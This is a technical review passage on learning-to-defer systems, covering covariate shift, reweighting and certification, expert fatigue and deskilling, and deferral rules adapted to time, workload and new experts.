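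*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes an outlier detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends unfamiliar cases straight to the human, without applying the deferral rule. The paper argues that the model and the rule are unreliable on these cases because both are machine-learned, while people often cope better with unfamiliar inputs. It cites work in which four-year-olds beat leading image-recognition systems on unfamiliar images.

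The training data can't confirm this assumption about the expert. A radiologist may diagnose a disease no better than the model does if it is new to both. The detector can also defer too many cases. Kamath and colleagues reject abstaining on all outliers for this reason, since question-answering models answer a fair number of unfamiliar questions correctly. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* therefore suggests adjusting the detector's sensitivity after deployment, using a small set of new cases with known outcomes.

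### Reweighting the old cases

If the old data contain every kind of case that occurs in the new mix, the developer can multiply each old case's loss by w(x), which makes the weighted average over old cases equal the plain average over new ones. In the constant-score example, the weighted old data give 77.5% for never deferring and 85% for always deferring, so the developer would switch to always deferring and recover the 7.5 points. A score that separates easy from hard cases would be a better repair, because it gives 88% and the developer can pick the rule without weights.

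Weights make estimates noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Among 1,000 old labelled cases, 800 are easy with weight 0.375 and 200 are hard with weight 3.5, which gives

1,000² / 2,562.5 ≈ 390.

The 1,000 old cases give about as precise an estimate of overall accuracy on the new mix as 390 new cases would. If hard cases had made up only 1% of the old mix, their weight would be 70 and the 1,000 cases would be equivalent to about 20 new ones. Lawal and colleagues found that their weighted method abstained so often because the effective samples were small. Errors in the weights were not the cause, since the method abstained just as much with exact weights.

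Outside simulations, the developer has to estimate the weights, usually with a classifier that tells old cases from new ones, like the one Cai and colleagues train. If g(x) is the classifier's probability that x is new, the estimated weight is g(x) / (1 − g(x)) times the ratio of old to new cases in its training data. For a loss between 0 and 1, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the resulting estimate of the error on new cases is off by at most the average absolute error in the weights over old cases.

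This bound can be much larger than the actual error. Suppose the developer believes that the new mix is 40% easy and 60% hard, giving weights of 0.5 and 3. The average error in the ratio is then 0.80 × 0.125 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the bound allows an error of 20 points, but the estimated accuracy of the optimal system is off by only one point, at 89% instead of 88%. The two mistakes in the weights have opposite signs and nearly cancel because the system's error rate is similar on both kinds of case.

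### Certificates that can refuse

A service's operators may want a formal guarantee before they let the model answer new cases. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a guarantee that the model will answer at least a share β of the new cases and that at most a share α of its answers will be wrong. Without the minimum share β, a model could easily meet the error limit by answering almost nothing.

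Some guarantees cannot be met with any amount of data. If α = 10%, the model in the running example can answer every case on the old mix, since its overall error is exactly 10%. On the new mix, it can answer the 30% of cases that are easy, with an error of 5%, and then add hard cases until the average error reaches 10%. This happens at 37.5% coverage, so a service that requires β = 50% needs a better model or a weaker guarantee.

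The procedure needs labelled old cases and unlabelled new cases. It assumes that, for a given x, the right answers and the model's outputs follow the same distribution as before, and that the density ratio does not exceed a known bound B. Before looking at the data, the developer fixes a list of confidence thresholds and divides the cases into a finite number of cells. The density ratio must be constant within each cell, and each threshold must accept or reject whole cells.

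1. Split the old data and the new data into two parts each. Use one part of each to estimate the density ratio in every cell from the cell's frequencies, and cap the estimates at B.
2. For each threshold, use the rest of the old data to compute an upper confidence limit on the weighted average of (error − α) over the cases the model would answer. It must lie below zero by a margin that covers possible errors in the estimated ratios.
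3. Use the rest of the new data to compute a lower confidence limit on the share of cases the model would answer. It must be at least β.
4. Among the thresholds that pass both tests, certify the one with the highest lower limit on coverage. If none passes, refuse and report which test failed.

Under these assumptions, the probability of certifying a false guarantee is at most a chosen δ. Halving the distance between β and the highest achievable coverage roughly quadruples the number of labelled cases needed. In simulations, the measured exponent for this relationship was −2.002, close to the predicted −2.

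Uneven weights matter only among the cases the model answers. In one family of simulations, a measure restricted to those cases had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of labels needed, compared with 0.03 for the overall effective sample size. In the running example, if the model answers only easy cases, those cases all have the same weight, so the 800 old easy cases count in full.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified 583 when given the exact density ratios and 8 when it had to estimate them. It never certified a false promise. Three simpler methods without the joint guarantee violated the promise significantly often, in 40, 108 and 662 settings. In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues moved a question-answering system from SQuAD to NewsQA, whose questions concern news articles, and the procedure did not certify it. In a later diagnosis, the highest achievable coverage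 was below the required minimum.

The procedure issued only eight certificates in 1,024 settings, so a service that uses estimated ratios should expect a refusal. The cells are also hard to do without, because the paper proves that if a developer knows only that the ratio is at most B, there are situations in which no valid procedure can reliably certify an achievable promise, however much data it has. But the assumption about cells can fail unnoticed. If one cell contains both easy and hard cases and the shift changes their proportions, the calculation fails in the same way as the constant 90% score. In simulations built to have this flaw, the procedure issued false certificates.

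The certificate also doesn't cover the expert, because the procedure treats a deferred case only as one the model didn't answer. In the running example, it could cover the 30% of cases that stay with the model but would give no guarantee for the 70% that are deferred.

### Ranking cases by a likelihood ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, look for a better order in which to accept cases. They apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. For any given rate of rejecting right answers, the lemma shows that the fewest wrong answers get through if the system accepts the cases with the highest ratio

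(frequency of x among right answers) / (frequency of x among wrong answers).

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals p(x) / (1 − p(x)) times a constant, the overall number of wrong answers per right one. Covariate shift changes the constant but not the order of the cases. In the example, the new mix raises the ratio from 2.1 to 5.5 for easy cases and from 0.26 to 0.68 for hard ones. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two kinds before the shift but accept both afterwards, so the service has to reset it even though the ranking is still right.

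The true ratio is unknown, and each practical score matches it only under certain conditions. The model's highest class probability matches it if that probability equals the true p(x) on every case. This condition is stricter than ordinary calibration, and the constant 90% does not meet it. One of the new scores measures whether a case lies closer to training examples that the model got right or to those it got wrong. This score is optimal for well-behaved distributions in the limit of infinite data.

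Heng and Soh tested these scores on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches and corrupted photographs. They measured the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all levels of coverage. For an image model based on CLIP, which matches pictures with text, ranking cases by the highest class probability gave 8.4%. A very simple existing score, the gap between the two highest raw outputs, reduced this to 5.7%, and combining it with the new distance score gave 5.0%. On shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination lowered the error rate only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

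This method addresses abstention, because its ratio doesn't take the expert into account. It ranks cases correctly for deferral only if the expert is about equally good on all of them. Soen and colleagues build a version for deferral by reweighting the data twice, once towards cases the model handles well and once towards cases the expert handles well. They defer a case when the ratio of its density under the second weighting to its density under the first is high enough. Both weightings start from the same data, so this ratio, unlike w(x), doesn't correct for a change between training and use.

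### When the right answer changes too

All of these repairs assume that the right answer for a given case has stayed the same, which unlabelled data can't confirm. For example, the disease variant from the previous section lowers the model's accuracy on easy cases from 95% to 75% without changing the mix of cases. The features have the same distribution as before, and so do the model's scores and deferral decisions, which depend only on the features. Every density ratio therefore equals 1, and reweighting changes nothing. The certificate's calculation gives the same result as before, even though the system's accuracy has fallen by 16 percentage points.

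Two of the datasets that Lawal and colleagues used show this. One has real readings from a cheap air-quality sensor, with data up to the end of November for training and the following winter for testing. On any single feature, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed the relationship between its readings and the true carbon monoxide level. The other has simulated readings from jet engines that develop a new type of fault. In both datasets, the training and test features overlap so much that the weighted method gives an answer instead of abstaining, even though its guarantee no longer applies.

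Some changes in the right answers can be detected. If a disease becomes more common but looks the same as before in patients who have it, the mix of features changes too. The expert's answers on deferred cases can also reveal a change. On the hard cases in the example, the expert agrees with the model 72% of the time. If the disease changes so that the model is right on 90% of these cases instead of 70%, agreement rises to 85%. But agreement could also reach 85% if the expert had started copying the model, and the cases the model keeps have no expert answers to compare.

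The dependable check is to label a random sample of new cases, including ones the model answered. For a drop as large as the one above, 50 easy cases are enough. The model would typically get two or three of them wrong if nothing had changed, and twelve or thirteen with the new variant.

### Experiments on deferral itself

Few experiments test deferral on a changed mix of cases, and most of those use a larger model as the expert. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, a small image classifier could pass pictures to a larger one. Both were trained on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 500 pictures each for some classes and 50 each for the rest. The test set had equal numbers of every class. The larger classifier was more accurate on the rare classes. A learned rule did better than a plain confidence threshold because it predicted which pictures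 only the larger classifier would get right and passed those on. Its advantage grew as more classes were made rare.

Soen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with more datasets and other defects in the training data, such as wrong labels. All methods performed similarly on clean data. When the training data was flawed, their own method usually came first or second, while confidence thresholds did extremely badly on one set of skin images with a specialist expert. The rule that predicts where only the expert is right did very well on the rare classes of CIFAR-100 but failed on a set of tissue images, possibly because it overfitted. Deferral would do worse under a real shift than in these tests, because here the deferral rule was trained on clean data like the test data and the change affected only the two classifiers.

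Routers for language models come closer to a real shift. A router picks which of several models should answer a query, so it acts as a deferral rule with models as the experts. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers on science and engineering questions and tested them on humanities and social sciences. They scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than the same routers trained on a broad mixture. The router with the largest drop had been the best of the six under broad training, at 91.3%, and fell to fourth place, so performance on the old mix was a poor guide to which router to choose for the new one. *SeLMRoute* (2026) also found lower accuracy for every method when it left a whole dataset out of the router's training.

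A router can lose little accuracy and still become pointless if sending every query to one model would do as well. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, ignoring cost, none of the routers it tested beat the best single model on unfamiliar queries. The paper adds that language models answer partly at random, so some of the gains that seem available from routing may be luck in a single sampled response. In the running example, the equivalent would be a deferral rule that does no better than the expert alone, at 85%, although the optimal rule would still add three points.

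*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with a harder task, in which agents act over many steps and can hand control to an expert. The agent never interacts with the expert during training, and the test environment also differs from the training one. The experts are simulated. None of these experiments uses people as experts, so none measures what happens to a radiologist's accuracy when deferrals rise from 200 a day to 700.

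## When the expert tires, drifts or loses skill

A harder mix of cases gives the expert more work, which may make them less accurate. Researchers have measured how people's accuracy changes over a day or months, but mostly in settings without a deferral system, and the size of the change depends heavily on the setting.

### Changes within a working day

Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Specificity, the share of normal images that a reader correctly calls normal, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. It didn't decline steadily, since it was 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and 73.95% later. The radiologists' ability to find cancers didn't change significantly. Each radiologist contributed only one set of readings, so the early and late morning figures describe different people and can't show that any one reader got worse.

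A third of the workshop's cases were malignant, far more than in ordinary screening. On that set, an 11-point drop in specificity lowers overall accuracy by about 7 points. Where cancers are rare, the same drop would lower accuracy by nearly 11 points.

Figures from routine work are less dramatic. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports on 10,090 body scans read by 32 radiology fellows. Errors that affected later care occurred in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,937,312 Norwegian screening readings by their position in the batch. Further into a batch, readers raised fewer false alarms, unlike in the workshop, but also found fewer cancers. A reader can thus improve on healthy patients while getting worse on sick ones, which a single accuracy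 figure would hide.

Crowd workers drift too, though few drift far. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 people each labelled 200 small photographs in one session. Mou and colleagues compared each person's first 100 answers with their last 100 and found 18 people (0.7%) whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. If every annotator had kept a constant accuracy of 94.9%, the average, chance would have produced about one such fall. Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so harder pictures weren't the cause. Half of the 18 failed the dataset's attention checks, so they may have stopped trying.

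In the running example, even an 11-point drop would leave the expert with 74% accuracy on hard cases, still above the model's 70%. The system would lose 2.2 points of accuracy, and no deferral rule could recover them.

### Skill after months of work with AI

A loss of skill may last longer than fatigue, which usually passes overnight. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen, and the date of each later examination determined whether the tool was on. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least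 one precancerous growth or cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The endoscopists may have been busier or more tired rather than less skilled. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study also has no data on how long the endoscopists inspected the bowel. The later patients included more men, which should raise the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should lower it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still considers residual confounding likely and adds that the paper does not make clear whether all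 the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

The examinations with AI are a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate in the same months was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, although a randomised trial had found a relative gain of about 20% from this device. The drop isn't statistically significant after adjustment, but it would fit a change that affected all examinations that winter. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI looked good in some earlier trials partly because doctors in those trials had become worse at detection without it.

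A later trial found no significant loss of skill after AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's results differed significantly between the two periods without AI. However, the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss among experienced endoscopists, because the confidence interval extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

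Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while in Norway the tool had been removed. The effect may fade once AI is removed. A deferral system is closer to the Polish arrangement, because the model stays in use while the expert handles the deferred cases alone. But in both countries AI helped doctors with their cases, whereas deferral takes cases away from them, and nobody has measured how that affects their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

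### A rule that depends on the time

Suppose an expert does drift far enough to fall behind the model. The simplest repair is a deferral rule that takes the time into account. Let t be the position of a case in the session, and let a_t(x) be the expert's accuracy at that point on cases with features x. Mou and colleagues assume that the task itself is stable, so p(x) doesn't depend on t. They also assume that deferring one case has no effect on the expert's accuracy on the next. The system can then minimise its chance of error separately for each x and t, and the optimal rule is to

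defer at time t exactly when a_t(x) ≥ p(x).

Suppose the expert is right on 90% of cases in the first half of the session and 60% in the second, for both kinds of case. The average is 75%, so a rule that ignores time defers all the hard cases and gets 75% of them right. The time-dependent rule defers hard cases only in the first half and leaves the rest to the model, which gets 70% of them right. It therefore gets (90% + 70%) / 2 = 80% of the hard cases right, which raises overall accuracy from 91% to 92%.

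Their method, Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer (EDA-L2D), trains such a rule with the 2020 loss. It comes in two versions.

- The per-step version has a separate defer output for every time step. All steps can share the class outputs, since the task doesn't change.
- The recurrent version uses a network with a memory. At each step it receives the current case and whether the expert was right the last time the system checked, and it updates its memory before deciding.

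The consistency proof for the per-step version replaces a(x) with a_t(x) in the original calculation, so the comparison with p(x) is correct at every step.

For the recurrent version, a_t(x) becomes the expert's accuracy given both x and the history H of earlier cases and outcomes. The proof then further assumes that H adds no information about the right answer once x is known, and that the network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. The histories in use must also resemble those in training, but they differ somewhat. In training, the history records whether the expert was right on every case. In use, it records this only for deferred cases and carries the last known outcome forward in between, so the rule's own decisions affect the history.

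Mou and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary deferral system trained on the same data without the time information. For CIFAR-10, they chose three of the 18 annotators and simulated experts whose accuracy matched theirs at each point in the session. For the hate speech data, a set of tweets in three classes, they invented three accuracy curves. The chest X-rays come from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images.

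| Simulated expert | Without time | Per-step | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, lapses briefly and recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, starts slowly and declines late | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up and then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
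| Hate speech, improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-rays, general department | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The X-ray rows show the AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random image with a finding above a random image without it. All the X-ray methods used a separate model for each weekday, so the gain comes from tracking changes in the expert within a day.

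These results show that the method can exploit a strong drift, but not that radiologists drift this much. The pattern for the X-ray expert comes from a study of 117,402 reports by residents, which measured how closely each draft matched the version corrected by senior staff. This agreement is only indirectly related to diagnostic accuracy. After the pattern is amplified, the simulated radiologist's accuracy swings between about 50% and 100% over a week, which Mou and colleagues describe as a stress test.

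### What the expert's recent record adds

When the drift in use matches the drift in training, the recurrent version can predict the expert's accuracy almost entirely from the position in the session. Most of its gain therefore comes from knowing the pattern in advance rather than from feedback on the expert. On CIFAR-10, withholding all feedback reduces the gain by 0.36 points out of 3.32 for one annotator, and by 0.03 and 0.05 points for the other two.

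Mou and colleagues also replayed the three annotators' real answers. The recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated results, although with 200 answers per person the smallest gain could be due to chance. In this test the expert's errors depend on the image, as they do in real life. But the replay uses the same 200 answers that supplied the accuracy curves for training, so it doesn't test whether a person whose accuracy drops after 120 images today will decline at the same point tomorrow.

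Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the known pattern. In one test, the expert became 15 points less accurate for five steps, and feedback then added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators. Even so, the recurrent version's advantage over the ordinary system shrank, falling from 0.90 to 0.15 points for the annotator who starts slowly and declines late. Feedback also helped less when it was delayed. When outcomes arrived only every ten steps, their contribution for the annotator who collapses late fell from 0.36 to 0.15 points. Randomly reversing 30% of the outcomes reduced it only to 0.27 points.

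Memory can also hurt performance. In another test, sessions ran ten steps longer than any in training. When the slow starter was 10 points less accurate than expected in those steps, the recurrent version did 1.58 points worse than the system that ignores time. The per-step version reused its last defer output and stayed ahead in every variant of the test.

Feedback adds so little partly because a session contains few outcomes. Suppose the running service handles 100 cases in a session and defers the 20 hard ones. An alarm triggered by six or more errors in those 20 would catch an expert whose accuracy has dropped from 85% to 65% about three times in four, and it would wrongly flag a rested expert 7% of the time. But by then the session is over. A rule based on the record works better where experts answer hundreds of deferred cases a day and someone checks the answers within minutes, which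 is rare in medicine.

### When deferral itself tires the expert

Time of day is a poor guide to fatigue if fatigue depends on how much work the system sends the expert. Each deferral then adds to the workload and lowers the expert's accuracy, which should change later deferrals. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) include this feedback in their formulation of the problem and call their method FALCON.

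FALCON describes the expert by a curve with a warm-up followed by a decline. Let n be the number of cases the expert has handled in a session of L cases. Up to n = u·L, the expert's accuracy is

w(n) = start + (peak − start) · (n / (u·L))²,

and after that it is

w(n) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k · (n − v·L))).

Here u marks the peak and v the middle of the decline, both as a share of the session, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of their examples, the start is 0.9, the peak 1, the floor 0.7, k = 0.1, v = 0.375 and u = 0.05. With L = 100, the expert starts near 90% and peaks at the fifth case. Accuracy is still about 98% after 10 deferred cases but falls to 73% after 60. The expert's chance of being right drops from 85.4% on the 37th deferral to 84.6% on the 38th, so a model that is right on 85% of all cases should take over near the 38th.

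Suppose the expert in the running service follows this curve on both kinds of case, and the system defers only the hard ones. With 20 hard cases in a session, the expert averages 96.7%. If the mix then changes to 70 hard cases, an operator who treats this figure as fixed would predict a system accuracy of 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 96.7% = 96.2%. But over 70 cases the expert averages only 85.5%, and the system reaches 88.3%. The change in the mix lowers the expert's accuracy, even though the right answers and the fatigue curve stay the same. The system should still defer the hard cases, because even on the last of them the expert's accuracy is above the model's 70%.

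The loop also changes what an optimal rule looks like. Comparing accuracies case by case is no longer enough, because a deferral now has a cost later on. Let V(n) be the highest expected number of right answers in the rest of the session if the expert has handled n cases so far. By the usual argument of dynamic programming, the system should defer the current case when

w(n + 1) − p(x) ≥ V(n) − V(n + 1).

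The left side is the immediate gain from asking the expert, and the right side is the loss from tiring the expert by one more case. If deferral caused no fatigue, the right side would be zero and the rule would again be to defer when the expert is at least as accurate as the model.

Suppose an expert on the same curve has handled five cases, and 15 easy cases are coming up, followed by 20 hard ones. A rule that compares the expert's accuracy with the model's defers every case, because the fresh expert beats even the model's 95% on easy cases. It gets an expected 32.6 of the 35 cases right, or about 93%. A rule that leaves the easy cases to the model and saves the expert for the hard ones gets an expected 33.6 right, or about 96%.

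FALCON doesn't calculate this price directly. It treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the next situation:

1. The state consists of the current case and the number of cases the expert has handled.
2. The system chooses the model or the expert. The count rises by one only if it chooses the expert.
3. It earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
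4. Over the whole session, the share of deferred cases must stay between two limits. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%.

The system learns by trial and error in simulated sessions, a method called reinforcement learning. Penalties for deferring too much or too little rise until the share of cases deferred settles within the limits. Each session uses a new fatigue curve drawn from a range, so the system has to cope with experts who tire differently.

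Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume a constant expert. They measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, where 100 means perfect accuracy at every coverage. The last three rows use fatigue patterns that the systems had not been retrained for.

| Test | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Slides of colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
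| Emotions in photographs | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Microscope images of mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, expert who hardly tires | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100, normal fatigue | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rapid fatigue | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When every method was trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test, FALCON led by only 0.8 with an expert who hardly tires, but by 5.0 with one who tires rapidly. Planning ahead accounts for part of this. Giving one of the older methods a memory, but no ability to plan ahead, helped when the system deferred little and hurt when it deferred a lot.

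FALCON's input includes the number of deferred cases but not whether the expert answered them correctly, so after 40 cases it can't distinguish an expert who tires quickly from one who doesn't. Its success with new fatigue patterns therefore comes from a policy that works reasonably well across the range of fatigue curves used in training, and there is no evidence of how well it would work outside that range.

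The closest thing to a test on people is a simulation based on a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive films. Zhang and colleagues used this decline to generate random errors on slides of colon tissue, a different task. FALCON did better than the other methods here too.

The simulation also leaves out much of what tires people or lets them recover. Every deferred case adds the same fatigue, whether easy or hard. Breaks don't reduce fatigue, and each new session starts with a fully rested expert. The expert's accuracy doesn't depend on the case, so the simulated person has no special knowledge of any kind of image. A deferral system normally sends experts the hardest cases, which probably tire them faster than in the simulation.

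### Choosing between time, record and workload

The theorems are narrower than the experiments might suggest. Mou and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right rule for an expert who changes, provided that the drift in use follows the same distribution as in training. Zhang and colleagues define their goal precisely but give no comparable theorem, and nothing guarantees that training finds the best policy or that a real expert's accuracy follows the curve. Apart from the three replayed annotators, all the experts in both papers are simulated. The only guarantee for a changed expert that needs no model of fatigue is the earlier bound, which limits regret to the average change in the expert's accuracy but does not correct for that change.

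The choice of rule depends on what drives the expert's accuracy and on what the service can observe.

| The rule uses | Suitable when | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The same pattern returns every session | Expert answers from many sessions, with their times | Unusual days |
| Recent record | Accuracy drops at unpredictable times | Quickly checked answers to many deferred cases | Sparse or late outcomes |
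| Workload | Accuracy depends on how many cases the system defers | A realistic range of fatigue curves | Breaks and differences in difficulty |

For most services, time is the sensible first measure of an expert's fatigue. It needs no feedback while the system is running, and in the CIFAR-10 tests the per-step version did about as well as the recurrent one. If the number of deferrals varies a lot from day to day, time is no longer a good measure, and the service should count cases as well.

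The effects of time and workload are hard to separate in ordinary records because experts who have worked longer have usually handled more cases. A service can separate them by randomly choosing days on which to defer more or fewer cases, and comparing accuracy at the same hour on the same kind of case. If the expert is 80% accurate at three in the afternoon after 20 or 60 cases, a time-based rule is enough. If accuracy differs, deferral is tiring the expert. The Polish centres couldn't make this comparison because their workload rose in the same winter that they introduced AI.

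A record-based rule is worth adding where sudden lapses are harmful and the service can check answers quickly. If the system stops deferring to an expert, however, the rule can't detect when that expert recovers. Mou and colleagues also warn that a running record of someone's mistakes could be used to monitor individual workers, and they want it used only for deferral decisions.

None of these rules would reliably catch a slow loss of skill. FALCON assumes a fresh expert at the start of each session, and EDA-L2D learns a daily or weekly pattern and relies on it repeating. An expert whose accuracy falls by half a percentage point a month would look normal on any given day but be six points worse after a year. To notice this, a service can test its experts every few months on cases with known answers, without AI, at the same hour and after a similar workload. With 400 cases per test and an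 accuracy near 85%, the standard error of the difference between two tests is about 2.5 points, so a six-point loss would stand out but a two-point loss would not.

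## When the expert is replaced by someone new

Even an expert whose accuracy never changes will go on holiday or leave, and someone else will answer the deferred cases. Suppose the newcomer in the running example is right on 98% of easy cases but only 65% of hard ones. The old rule still defers the hard cases, so the system is right on 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 89% of cases. The best rule for the newcomer defers the easy cases instead and leaves the hard ones to the model, which gives 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 92.4%. Of the 4 points lost, 3.4 are regret, which a new rule could recover, whereas most of the loss was unavoidable when the old expert's accuracy fell to 65% on all cases.

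The old rule can't adjust because nothing in its input identifies the expert. On a hard case, the 2020 loss trains the defer output to 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.46, so the predecessor's 85% accuracy is stored in the network's parameters. Before the softmax, the ideal scores are log P(y | x) for each possible answer y and log a(x) for deferring, up to a shared constant. A change of expert should therefore change only the defer score, and with a sufficiently flexible network the best classifier stays the same.

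When the expert changes, a network with limited capacity may need a new classifier as well as a new deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag want the model to adapt to the expert so that the pair does better than either alone, and their reweighted loss can give the classification term less weight on cases the expert gets right. The smaller that weight, the less the model learns about those cases. If a new expert is weak on them, neither the model nor the expert can answer them reliably, and retraining only the deferral rule won't help.

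### Experts as draws from a population

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) try to avoid retraining the system whenever one doctor replaces another, for example when a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage. They treat each expert as a random draw from a population, such as all the radiologists who might work at a hospital. These people have had similar training, so the system can learn something about a newcomer from the others.

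Write a_e(x) for the accuracy of expert e on cases with features x. The combined error is now an average over experts as well as cases, and the optimal rule is to

defer to expert e exactly when a_e(x) ≥ p(x).

The rule needs some description of the expert as a second input. For each training expert e who answered a case, the loss adds

−log q_e(y) − 1{m_e = y} · log q_e(defer),

where m_e is that expert's answer. The class scores depend only on x, while the defer score depends on x and on the description. For each expert, this is the 2020 loss again, so the same calculation shows that it is consistent. The experts need not all have answered the same cases, which makes ordinary hospital records easier to use.

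The description could be a list of facts about the expert, such as years in practice and certifications. Tailor and colleagues mostly use a context set, a small collection of cases with the correct answers and the expert's answers. They suggest that a doctor could provide one by diagnosing a few old cases before a shift.

The comparison system ignores the description and learns the accuracy of the average expert. Suppose half the experts in a population are right on 95% of hard cases and the other half on 65%. The average is 80%, which beats the model's 70%, so the average-expert system always defers hard cases and gets 80% of them right. A system that could distinguish the two kinds of expert would defer only to the better half and get 82.5% right. The gap comes from the weaker experts' shifts, when the average-expert system gets 65% of hard cases right and the model alone would get 70%.

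Tailor and colleagues simulated a more extreme version. Their model could only guess on one of three groups of cases, and the three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. With context sets of 60 answers, the population system never deferred to the worst expert and deferred all of that group of cases to the best. The average-expert system made the same choices for both experts.

### Fine-tuning or an encoder

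The developer can use the context set for fine-tuning. They train the average-expert system in advance. When a new person arrives, they run a few steps of gradient descent on that person's context set, updating only the final layers of the network. If a newcomer has no context set, the developer uses the average-expert system unchanged.

The alternative is an encoder, a network that turns each entry of the context set into a list of numbers and averages the lists. This average describes the expert, and a second, small network combines it with the features of the current case to produce the defer score. During training, the encoder learns which aspects of past answers predict whether an expert will be right, so neither network needs retraining for a new expert.

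An average over all the entries can hide the fact that a doctor who is poor overall is excellent on cases like the current one. Tailor and colleagues therefore built a version with attention, which gives more weight to entries that resemble the current case. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with the 100 classes merged into 20 broad ones. Each simulated expert always recognised three of the five original classes within each of four broad ones. With context sets of 100 answers, the version with attention did better than the plain encoder and much better than fine-tuning.

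The encoder is also faster, but the difference matters little when experts change infrequently. On 5,000 images, the fine-tuned system took 248 seconds and the encoder took 15. The test drew a new expert for every eight images, so fine-tuning ran 625 times, at about 0.4 seconds each. In a hospital that changes radiologists twice a day, fine-tuning would take less than a second per day.

### The tests on traffic signs and skin lesions

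The two applied tests used simulated experts with very uneven skills.

| | Traffic signs | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 43 | 7 |
| Classes each expert always gets right | 5 | 1 |
| Answers in a context set | 50 | 140 |
| Average answers per class | 1.2 | 20 |

On classes outside their specialty, experts gave the right answer with probability p and otherwise guessed. Tailor and colleagues varied p from 0.1, where the experts are narrow specialists, to 0.95, where they are nearly interchangeable. They trained with ten experts, then replaced five with new ones and drew one of these ten at random for each test case.

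The population system's advantage over the average-expert system was largest at p = 0.1 and shrank as p rose. The experts it consulted were right more often on the deferred cases, which raised the accuracy of the whole system. The gain was larger with the encoder than with fine-tuning. At p = 0.1, an expert recognises an unfamiliar traffic sign about 12% of the time. Accuracy on any given sign, averaged over the population, is about 22%, so the average expert is hardly ever worth consulting, even though each real expert is perfect on five signs. At p = 0.95, every expert is right at least 95% of the time on every sign, so knowing who is on duty adds almost nothing.

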